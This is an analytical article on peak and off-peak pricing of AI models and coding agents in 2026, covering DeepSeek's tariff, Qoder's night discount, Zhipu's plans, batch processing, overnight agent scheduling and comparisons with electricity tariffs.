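Under DeepSeek's new tariff, the short job costs roughly twice its old price off-peak, and the long job costs 2.7 times its old price. The long job's price rises more because most of its input comes from the cache, and DeepSeek raised the price of cached input sixfold. Customers who already ran long jobs overnight paid this increase and gained nothing from the new tariff.

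DeepSeek said it changed its prices to allocate resources more reasonably. That explains why the price differs between 11:00 and midnight, but not why the midnight price more than doubled. Rai (2026), in *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times*, points to DeepSeek's fundraising and its preparations to go public, which oblige its founder to consider investors for the first time. Wang Chao, founder of the Chinese think tank 文渊智库, had earlier told 北京商报 (republished by 千龙网) that DeepSeek's prices would rise at least to the level of other Chinese models. Those models' prices had also been rising. Zhipu raised its prices three times between February and April 2026, according to 证券时报.

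The new prices were still low by international standards. Rai puts V4-Pro's peak price at $3.96 per million output tokens, up from $0.87, while Anthropic charged $50 for Fable 5. Qoder had combined the same two steps on a smaller scale in June, when it replaced cheaper all-day offers with a night discount.

### Weekends, holidays and a cheaper model

DeepSeek soon cut its peak time from 49 to 35 hours a week by charging the off-peak rate all day at weekends, starting on Sunday 23 August. 钛媒体's *DeepSeek API计费调整，周末统一按低谷时段价格计费* (2026) reported the change the evening before. Because the tariff had started on a Monday, 22 August was the only Saturday on which customers paid the peak rate.

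On 19 September DeepSeek extended the off-peak rate to Chinese public holidays, according to 金融界's *DeepSeek发布API峰谷时间说明，调休上班周末及中国法定节假日全天均按空闲时段计费* (2026). China lengthens some holidays by moving workdays to a nearby weekend. DeepSeek charges the off-peak rate on those working weekends too, although offices are open, so it seems to have preferred a rule customers can remember over one that follows demand exactly.

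These changes suggest that DeepSeek had spare capacity on weekend days. Alibaba may have had some too, but Qoder's discount applied only at night, even on weekends, so its users paid the regular rate at noon on a Sunday. A company concerned mainly with congestion during office hours would have had little reason to charge the regular rate then.

DeepSeek has lowered its prices since August but still charges twice as much at peak hours as off-peak. On 10 September it replaced V4-Flash with V4.1-Flash, which costs 4 yuan per million output tokens off-peak and 8 yuan at peak, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek formally launches V4.1 Flash, routes V4 Pro requests to Flash* (2026). The off-peak price of uncached input returned to its pre-August level of 1 yuan, while output still cost twice as much as before August. DeepSeek (2026) attributed the lower prices to a more efficient design and said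 it was keeping the peak and off-peak rates to balance demand.

DeepSeek also planned to send all V4-Pro requests to the cheaper model from 14 September. It reversed this plan before then, according to *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash Pricing* (2026), a blog post by Yotta Labs, which sells access to AI models. The AI-generated text of 金融界's 19 September item still lists V4-Pro at 13.5 and 27 yuan.

OpenAI's flat price made the time of day less important for some customers. Yotta Labs reports that since 22 September OpenAI had offered GPT-6 Luna at $0.50 per million output tokens at any hour, compared with $0.60 off-peak and $1.20 at peak for V4.1-Flash. DeepSeek charges less for cached input. If both models needed the same amount of text, the 20-call job above would cost about 1.4 US cents with either model off-peak, and half as much with Luna as with V4.1-Flash at peak.

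### Resellers that charge one price all day

Prices that vary by hour can shift work only if the people who schedule it pay those prices. APIYI (2026), which resells access to AI models, responded to DeepSeek's change by charging its customers the peak rate at all hours, so they save nothing by waiting until evening. The company explained that it sends requests to more expensive copies of the models on Alibaba Cloud and on BytePlus, ByteDance's international cloud service, when DeepSeek's own service runs short of capacity.

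Yotta Labs sells V4-Pro output at a flat $2.97, halfway between DeepSeek's off-peak price of $1.98 and its peak price of $3.96. On output alone, Yotta is cheaper for customers who do more than half of their work at peak, and DeepSeek is cheaper for everyone else. If customers chose the cheaper provider, DeepSeek's peak demand would shrink without anyone changing their hours.

Agents are an exception, because Yotta apparently doesn't charge less for cached input. The 20-call job would cost about 50 US cents at Yotta, compared with 12 cents at DeepSeek's peak rate.

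### Allowances that shrink at busy hours

Companies that sell subscriptions can vary how much of the allowance each prompt uses by time of day. Zhipu does this in its GLM Coding Plan, which lets programmers use its GLM models inside coding tools. On its older plans, a prompt to GLM-5.2 or GLM-5.3 counts once off-peak and three times at peak. The cheapest of these plans therefore allows about 80 prompts to GLM-5.2 in five hours off-peak, but only about 27 at peak.

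Zhipu's newer plans use credits, as Qoder does, and charge half the standard rate off-peak. Peak hours are 14:00 to 18:00 on weekdays, so the lower rate applies for 148 of the 168 hours in a week. A premium seat on the team plan provides about 679 million tokens a week if used only at peak, and 1,357 million if used only off-peak.

Zhipu has adjusted these terms for holidays and new models. From 25 September to 7 October 2026, it applied the off-peak rate all day, including on three ordinary working days between two public holidays. Earlier in September, it gave subscribers extra use of GLM-5.3-Flash every night from 23:00 to 09:00. This promotion closely resembled Alibaba's, with the ten-hour window moved back by one hour.

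Baidu's cloud business sells a coding subscription that includes models from several companies. According to an undated comparison of coding plans, a request to Zhipu's GLM-5 uses three calls from the subscription's allowance at peak times and two off-peak, while a request to Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2.5 uses one at any hour. If that is right, whether the charge varies by hour depends on the model rather than the subscription, and Baidu may be passing on Zhipu's terms.

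For about two weeks in March 2026, Anthropic doubled Claude subscribers' five-hour usage allowance outside the busiest weekday hours. Late that month, it made subscribers use up the allowance faster between 05:00 and 11:00 Pacific time on weekdays, but left the weekly limits unchanged. It ended this peak-hour restriction for Claude Code, its coding agent, in May, when it announced that it had secured more computing capacity.

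Anthropic's busy hours ran from 20:00 to 02:00 Beijing time. The first four hours of Alibaba's discount fell within that period, when Anthropic had recently been rationing its own service. This further suggests that "off-peak" referred to the machines serving Asian customers, and that Americans who kept reaching their Claude usage limits were an obvious group for Alibaba to approach.

An allowance that varies by hour gives customers less reason to shift their work than a price that does. DeepSeek charges more for every peak request, even if a customer makes only one. A Zhipu or Claude subscriber who never reaches the limit has no reason to wait, and the company earns nothing extra from those who work at peak. The limits mostly affect the heaviest users, who also put the most load on the machines. Qoder's Credits work much the same way until a subscriber has to buy more.

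### A discount for waiting, at any hour

With batch processing, a provider offers a lower price that isn't tied to particular hours. The customer uploads a file of requests, and the provider runs them when it has free machines and returns a file of answers, usually within 24 hours. OpenAI introduced its half-price version in April 2024, ten months before DeepSeek's night discount. Anthropic and Google later introduced the same discount, and Alibaba Cloud's Model Studio also offers it.

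Doubleword, which specialises in batch work, sells the same model as DeepSeek but charges less to customers who can wait for an answer. Doubleword's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813* lists prices per million output tokens of $3.96 for an immediate answer, $2.97 for a delayed one and $1.98 for one within 24 hours. The highest and lowest of these are the same as DeepSeek's peak and off-peak prices. A customer can therefore get the same 50% reduction by using DeepSeek off-peak or by giving Doubleword up to 24 hours to answer.

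A queue gives the provider more flexibility than a fixed tariff. Under its fixed tariff, DeepSeek has to guess in advance when its machines will be free, and it had to correct its guess about weekends within a week. A provider with a queue can run jobs whenever demand drops, even on a Tuesday afternoon. Its customers don't need a timetable or have to know which country's office hours determine the load.

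The customer gives up control over when the work finishes. DeepSeek's longest peak period is four hours, so customers wait at most that long for the low rate, and the answer then arrives at normal speed. A QoderWork user who thinks of a task at 08:00 has to wait 14 hours for the discount, but can still count on the agent working through the night.

Batch processing is also a poor fit for agents. It works well for classifying 10,000 customer reviews, because no answer depends on another. An agent can't write its second request until it has the answer to its first. If each of 20 calls went into a queue with a 24-hour limit, the sales report from the earlier example could take up to 20 days. This is probably the best practical reason for Qoder to base its discount on the time of day, since a night rate lets the agent make all its calls one after another and finish by morning.

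Flexible processing falls between the two. OpenAI introduced its version, flex processing, in April 2025. It charges the batch price for ordinary requests that may take longer or fail when no machine is available. Google has added a similar option for its Gemini models. An agent can use flexible processing if its software waits and tries again when the provider refuses a request at a busy time.

### Was Qoder the first?

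Qoder presented pricing by the time of day as new to AI coding tools, but DeepSeek had already offered it for AI models in 2025. DeepSeek's discount covered almost the same part of the night, was about as large for one of its two models (75% off, compared with Qoder's 60% to 80%), and ended nine months before Qoder's began. Programmers could get it in any coding tool that accepted a DeepSeek account. But DeepSeek was selling access to models, not a coding tool, so its discount doesn't quite disprove Qoder's claim.

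The subscriptions are better counterexamples. In March 2026, the amount of work that subscribers to Claude Code, a coding tool, could do depended on the hour. Zhipu's plan is even closer to Qoder's scheme because it also sells a fixed allowance and multiplies the charge for certain models at certain times. Zhipu applies its threefold peak rate to GLM-5-Turbo, a model it released in March, so the rule is probably older than Qoder's discount, though its starting date is uncertain.

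Qoder's discount at quiet times and these companies' restrictions at busy times both make a monthly allowance go further off-peak. Qoder could reply that it lowered a price rather than restricting use, but for someone with a monthly allowance the difference is mostly one of presentation. Qoder can fairly claim that it was early to advertise the low rate as a reason to use a coding agent at night, and that its 80% discount was larger than its rivals'.

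In August, 证券时报 instead credited DeepSeek with the first regular peak and off-peak tariff for a commercial Chinese model. The word "regular" excludes temporary promotions, such as most of Qoder's discounts and perhaps DeepSeek's own 2025 discount, but it would not exclude Zhipu's plan if that was already in force.

The table sets the main designs side by side, with all hours in Beijing time:

| Service | When the rate changes | Low-rate hours per week | Low rate as a share of the high rate | In force |
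|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek API, 2025 | Lower 00:30–08:30 daily | 56 | 50% (V3), 25% (R1) | 26 February to 5 September 2025 |
| Claude subscriptions | Allowance used faster 20:00–02:00, from Monday evening to early Saturday | 138 | Not published | From late March 2026; ended for Claude Code in May |
| Qoder, Qwen3.7-Max | Lower 22:00–08:00 daily | 70 | 20% or 40% | 23 June to 30 September 2026 |
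| DeepSeek API, 2026 | Higher 09:00–12:00 and 14:00–18:00 on weekdays | 133 | 50% | Since 17 August 2026; weekends exempt since 23 August |
| Zhipu coding plan, credits | Higher 14:00–18:00 on weekdays | 148 | 50% | By September 2026 |
| Batch processing at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | No fixed hours; the provider chooses | 168 | 50% | Since 2024 at OpenAI |

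## Did users move their work to the night?

Neither Alibaba nor DeepSeek has published hourly usage figures from before and after it changed its prices, so nobody outside the companies can say how much work moved. Qoder's July press release promotes overnight batches but doesn't report how many customers ran them. The discount terms, which Qoder has updated several times since June, contain no usage figures either.

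Public traffic data don't show whether users moved their work to the night. Alibaba's *ServeGen* study describes requests from before the discount. Zhu's hourly data from an inference marketplace cover October 2026, after both companies had changed their prices, and include no earlier month for comparison.

Qoder's published user totals give little indication of when people work. Its release notes of late August reported more than 6 million users, and the total had passed 8 million by 2 December, according to 智通财经's *阿里云Qoder发布QBot主动式AI智能体 打造可自主协同的云端AI团队* (2026).

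Chinese users had at least noticed time-based prices. 快科技's *DeepSeek再次调整价格政策* (2026) reports that users jokingly call DeepSeek's peak price "Liang Wenfeng", after the company's founder, and its off-peak price "Liang Wengu". *Feng* sounds like the Chinese word for "peak", and *gu* means "valley". The article advises readers to run long tasks over the autumn holidays and control them from a phone, but it doesn't report whether anyone did.

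### What would count as evidence

A rise in use after 22:00 would not prove that users had moved their work. Daytime requests from the United States arrive at night, Beijing time, and a low price can lead people to do work they would otherwise have skipped.

Suppose users in China used 100 units of computing by day and 20 at night before the discount, then 90 by day and 50 at night afterwards. Night use rose by 30 units, but day use fell by only 10, so at most 10 units moved from day to night, and only 10 units of daytime capacity became free.

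Qoder could run a better test with its own records. The night discount on the Ultimate tier lapsed for six days between its two phases. If the discount moves work to the night, the tier's night-time share of use should have dropped during the gap and recovered afterwards. Qoder would need to interpret the result carefully, because users could have switched to Qwen3.8-Max, which kept its own night discount, or delayed jobs in the hope that the offer would return.

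### How the overnight routine works

Alibaba's suggested routine begins with either a scheduled task or a long assignment started at bedtime. According to Qoder's *Scheduled Tasks*, a QoderWork user can schedule the sales report from the earlier example by asking for it in a chat and naming a time, or by filling in a form with the time, the instructions and the folder that holds the spreadsheets.

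At the chosen time, the program on the user's computer opens a new conversation, runs the instructions and saves the results. The next morning the user opens that conversation, reads what the agent did and asks for corrections. Corrections after 08:00 use Credits at the regular rate.

The guide itself does little to encourage night work. All six of its detailed examples run between 08:30 and 18:00, so a user in Beijing who copied them would never get the discount. Some of them could easily move:

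| Example in Qoder's guide | Suggested time | Could it run at the night rate in Beijing? |
|---|---|---|
| News digest | Weekdays, 08:30 | Yes, if it finishes before 08:00 |
| Competitor report | Monday, 10:00 | Yes, early on Monday |
| Sorting the day's downloads | Weekdays, 18:00 | Yes, between 22:00 and midnight |
| Sales or other data report | Daily, 09:30 | Only if the new data arrive overnight |
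| Briefing for a 15:00 meeting | Same day, 14:00 | Yes, if the meeting is already in the calendar |
| Summary of the day's email | Weekdays, 17:00 | No, because it flags messages to answer that day |

The downloads job has to run before midnight because its instructions refer to files added "today". Moving a job can therefore mean rewriting its instructions as well as changing the time.

Users outside China have to check whether their scheduled tasks run during the discount hours, because QoderWork schedules tasks in the computer's own time zone while Alibaba sets the discount hours in UTC. A daily task at 09:30 in New York gets the low rate in winter but runs half an hour too early for it in summer.

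### What can stop a job overnight

If the computer is asleep or off when a task is scheduled to run, QoderWork skips the task and marks it as missed. The user can start it by hand in the morning, but the discount may have ended by then. A setting called Keep System Awake stops the computer from sleeping, but the user has to turn it on.

Leaving a computer on also costs money. If a laptop draws 20 watts and electricity costs 0.6 yuan per kilowatt-hour, ten hours cost 0.12 yuan, most of the 0.16 yuan that the night rate might save on the small reference task in mainland China. A desktop computer that draws 60 watts would cost 0.36 yuan, more than the saving. For a long job, or several jobs in one night, the electricity hardly matters.

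An agent may also stop to ask for permission. In the new Qoder application, which replaces QoderWork for many users, the default setting is "Ask for approval". According to Qoder's *Access Permissions*, an agent with this setting can edit files in its workspace but has to ask before it goes online, changes files elsewhere or runs most terminal commands. A user who assigns a research job at 22:00 and goes to bed could find it still waiting for approval in the morning.

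The agent may wait indefinitely for the answer. Qoder states that pending requests "do not automatically time out" in Qoder Cloud Agents, a service that lets companies run agents from their own software.

A long pause removes nearly all of the saving. Suppose the hypothetical 20-call job again uses 10 Credits at 1.0x, in proportion to its input tokens and without caching. If the agent makes three calls on Qwen3.7-Max at night and then waits until 08:30 for permission, the whole job uses about 4.8 Credits, compared with 5 if it runs entirely by day at the standard rate and 1 if it runs entirely at night.

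Users can avoid the pause by letting the agent use tools without the usual confirmations. Qoder offers an "Execution authorization" switch that allows this for scheduled tasks on the user's own computer. With the switch on, a scheduled task is more reliable overnight than an ordinary request made at bedtime, which follows the normal permission setting.

The most permissive setting, "Full access", lets the agent delete files, run commands and use the internet without asking. Qoder warns against using it with untrusted web content or confidential credentials unless unrestricted access is necessary and someone is monitoring the task, which a sleeping user can't do. With "Auto approve", the agent asks only when Qoder detects a possible risk, but one such request can stop a job until morning.

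More ordinary problems include an expired website login, which leaves the agent at a sign-in page, and a spreadsheet column that a colleague has renamed. Vague instructions are harder to correct at night because nobody is there to clarify them.

Despite the 80% discount, an early mistake can waste more Credits at night than by day. Suppose the same agent misreads a column in its third call and bases the rest of the report on it. By day, a user who notices after the fifth call can stop the task after using about 0.5 Credits at the standard rate. At night, with nobody watching, the agent makes all 20 calls and uses 1 Credit. That is twice as much, and the user has also waited overnight for a faulty report.

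### Cloud tasks and QBot

An agent running on a remote computer can keep working while the user's laptop is asleep. Qoder's command-line agent has a cloud mode that lets users send a task and then switch off their own machine. Qoder recommends this mode for long jobs such as bulk code changes and large code reviews.

According to Qoder's release notes, scheduled cloud tasks became available in the main Qoder application only on 23 September 2026. The 80% night discount on Qwen3.7-Max ended a week later, so for most of the original offer period, an office worker who followed Alibaba's advice in QoderWork had to leave a computer running.

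Cloud tasks can't read the user's folders. A user can instead attach up to 20 files totaling 100 MiB, enough for twelve ordinary spreadsheets. But Qoder uploads them when the user saves the task, so a nightly report would presumably keep using the old copies unless the user replaced them or connected the agent to an online source.

On 2 December 2026 Qoder launched QBot, a group of cloud agents that it presents as an AI team available around the clock. According to the company's description, reproduced in *Qoder 发布 QBot* (杨, 2026), a user gives QBot a goal in conversation, and it divides the work, assigns parts to other bots, and returns reports or screenshots for the user to check. Its cloud tasks continue when the user's computer is off.

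This removes the first obstacle only for work that can stay in the cloud. If a job needs files or a development environment on a particular computer, QBot can delegate that part to the computer, but the computer has to be online.

QBot still asks for permission and missing information. According to 智通财经, it first tries to solve problems by itself, which should mean fewer pauses. In the company's own test, it built an Android application, checked that users could select, crop and save a picture, and returned screenshots to an engineer. This demonstration doesn't show how often QBot completes a night's work without help.

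Phones can also help with the problem. Since 8 September, Qoder users have been able to control tasks on their computers from a phone, and they can also answer an agent's questions in a web browser. This is useful to someone who is out for the evening, but not to someone who is asleep.

Anthropic's Claude has similar limits. Anthropic says scheduled tasks in Cowork, its agent for office work, run remotely even when the user's computer is asleep. But a task that needs a tool set to "Always ask" may wait for the user's answer or finish without the tool.

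It is unclear whether QBot gets the night rate. Qoder's published terms date from November and don't mention it. Subscribers received 1,000 Credits that work only in QBot, so many early users would have had little reason to wait for a discount anyway.

### Which work can wait

The tasks best suited to night work aren't due soon and need no decisions along the way. Qoder advises users to automate tasks with clear inputs and a result they can check, and to test a task by hand first if every run needs fresh judgment. A large code review meets these conditions if the agent only has to list problems. A major redesign of the same code probably doesn't, because the programmer would want to choose between approaches before the agent built one.

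The number of rounds of comments matters as much as the length of each round. A presentation that needs three rounds might take an afternoon by day, but it would take three nights if the agent worked only at night, even if each round lasted 20 minutes. Users could run the long first draft at night and make the corrections, which should be small, by day.

Conversation is the hardest kind of use to move to another time. A programmer who asks why a test failed needs the answer before continuing, and an agent that replies to customers has to run when customers write.

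Regular monitoring, such as an hourly price check, can't move entirely to the night, but 10 of the check's 24 daily runs fall within the discount hours anyway. On Qwen3.8-Max under the November terms, the discount reduces the daily charge by 25% if every run is the same size. Qoder would record a lot of discounted night use from such tasks even though nobody had moved any work.

### Would a company change its working hours?

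A few Chinese businesses have reportedly reorganised their work around the price of computing. One firm is said to have changed its attendance and lunch hours in response to DeepSeek's peak prices. Some studios that make short dramas, which are phone serials with very short episodes, reportedly render their video at night because computing has become more expensive. The sourcing is too thin to show that either practice is common.

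Changing lunch hours is at least a logical response to DeepSeek's pricing. The two weekday peak periods, which The Standard also reports, leave a gap from 12:00 to 14:00, so employees could prepare jobs in the morning, start them at noon and review the results after lunch. Night rendering is also plausible, because staff make the creative decisions beforehand and don't need to be present for the slow part.

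Scheduling employees' work around the tariff may cost a firm more than it saves. At DeepSeek's August prices for V4-Pro, moving the hypothetical 20-call job out of peak hours saves about 0.40 yuan. An employee who runs ten such jobs a day would save 4 yuan. If the employee costs the firm 50 yuan an hour, five extra minutes of planning or waiting each day would cancel the saving.

Moving longer jobs to off-peak hours would save more. Ten jobs of 100 calls each would save about 31 yuan a day, the cost of 37 minutes of the same employee's time. A company with large automated jobs could gain from moving them, but one whose staff mostly ask short questions would lose money by rearranging their day. If software could start the jobs during off-peak hours, neither company would need to change its lunch hour.

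### What electricity trials suggest

Electricity companies have tested time-based prices far more thoroughly than AI companies have. *Arcturus 2.0* (2017), a review by the economists Ahmad Faruqui, Sanem Sergici and Cody Warner, combines the results of 63 trials, which tested more than 300 combinations of prices and technology. Customers reduced their peak use by about 5% on average when peak electricity cost twice as much as off-peak electricity, and by about 10% when it cost four times as much.

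Equipment that responds to prices automatically, such as thermostats, increased the average reduction at the four-to-one ratio to about 16%. Many of the trials relied on volunteers, who were probably more willing than the average customer to change their habits.

DeepSeek's two-to-one tariff would reduce peak use by about 5% if AI users behaved like these households. QoderWork's daytime rate was five times its off-peak rate at launch, and two and a half times after Qoder halved the daytime rate. Users of the illustrative fleet would have to move 26% of their daytime work to make day and night use equal, so even a 16% reduction would fall well short.

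Industrial users offer a closer comparison, because they can reschedule large processes. According to 钛媒体, Zhejiang's tariff document estimates that a steel company using a billion kilowatt-hours a year could save more than 20 million yuan by moving 10% of its peak use to cheaper hours. If the company pays an average of 0.6 yuan per kilowatt-hour, that is about 3% of its electricity bill. This official estimate does not measure how much use companies actually moved.

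The comparison with electricity holds best for routine work. A report that can run at any time before morning can wait for the discount, just as a load of washing can wait for cheaper electricity, but a question during a meeting needs an immediate answer. In both industries, a price change has little effect on people who don't notice it or find it too much trouble to respond.

Off-peak prices could shift AI work much more than household electricity use, because users can move a whole job without changing when they cook or turn on the lights. But AI users also have more ways to avoid a high price, such as switching to a cheaper model or another company during peak hours. That reduces the first company's peak without moving any work to the night.

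Subscriptions weaken the comparison further. Households in a typical electricity trial pay less for each unit they move, but a Qoder subscriber with spare Credits saves no money by moving work to the night. Cheap computing may also create more new work than cheap electricity does, because an agent can always produce another report, while a household has a limited amount of laundry.

Qoder's scheduler runs jobs at the times users set, regardless of price. A job set to run on Qwen3.7-Max at 23:00 every night used five times as many Credits after 30 September.
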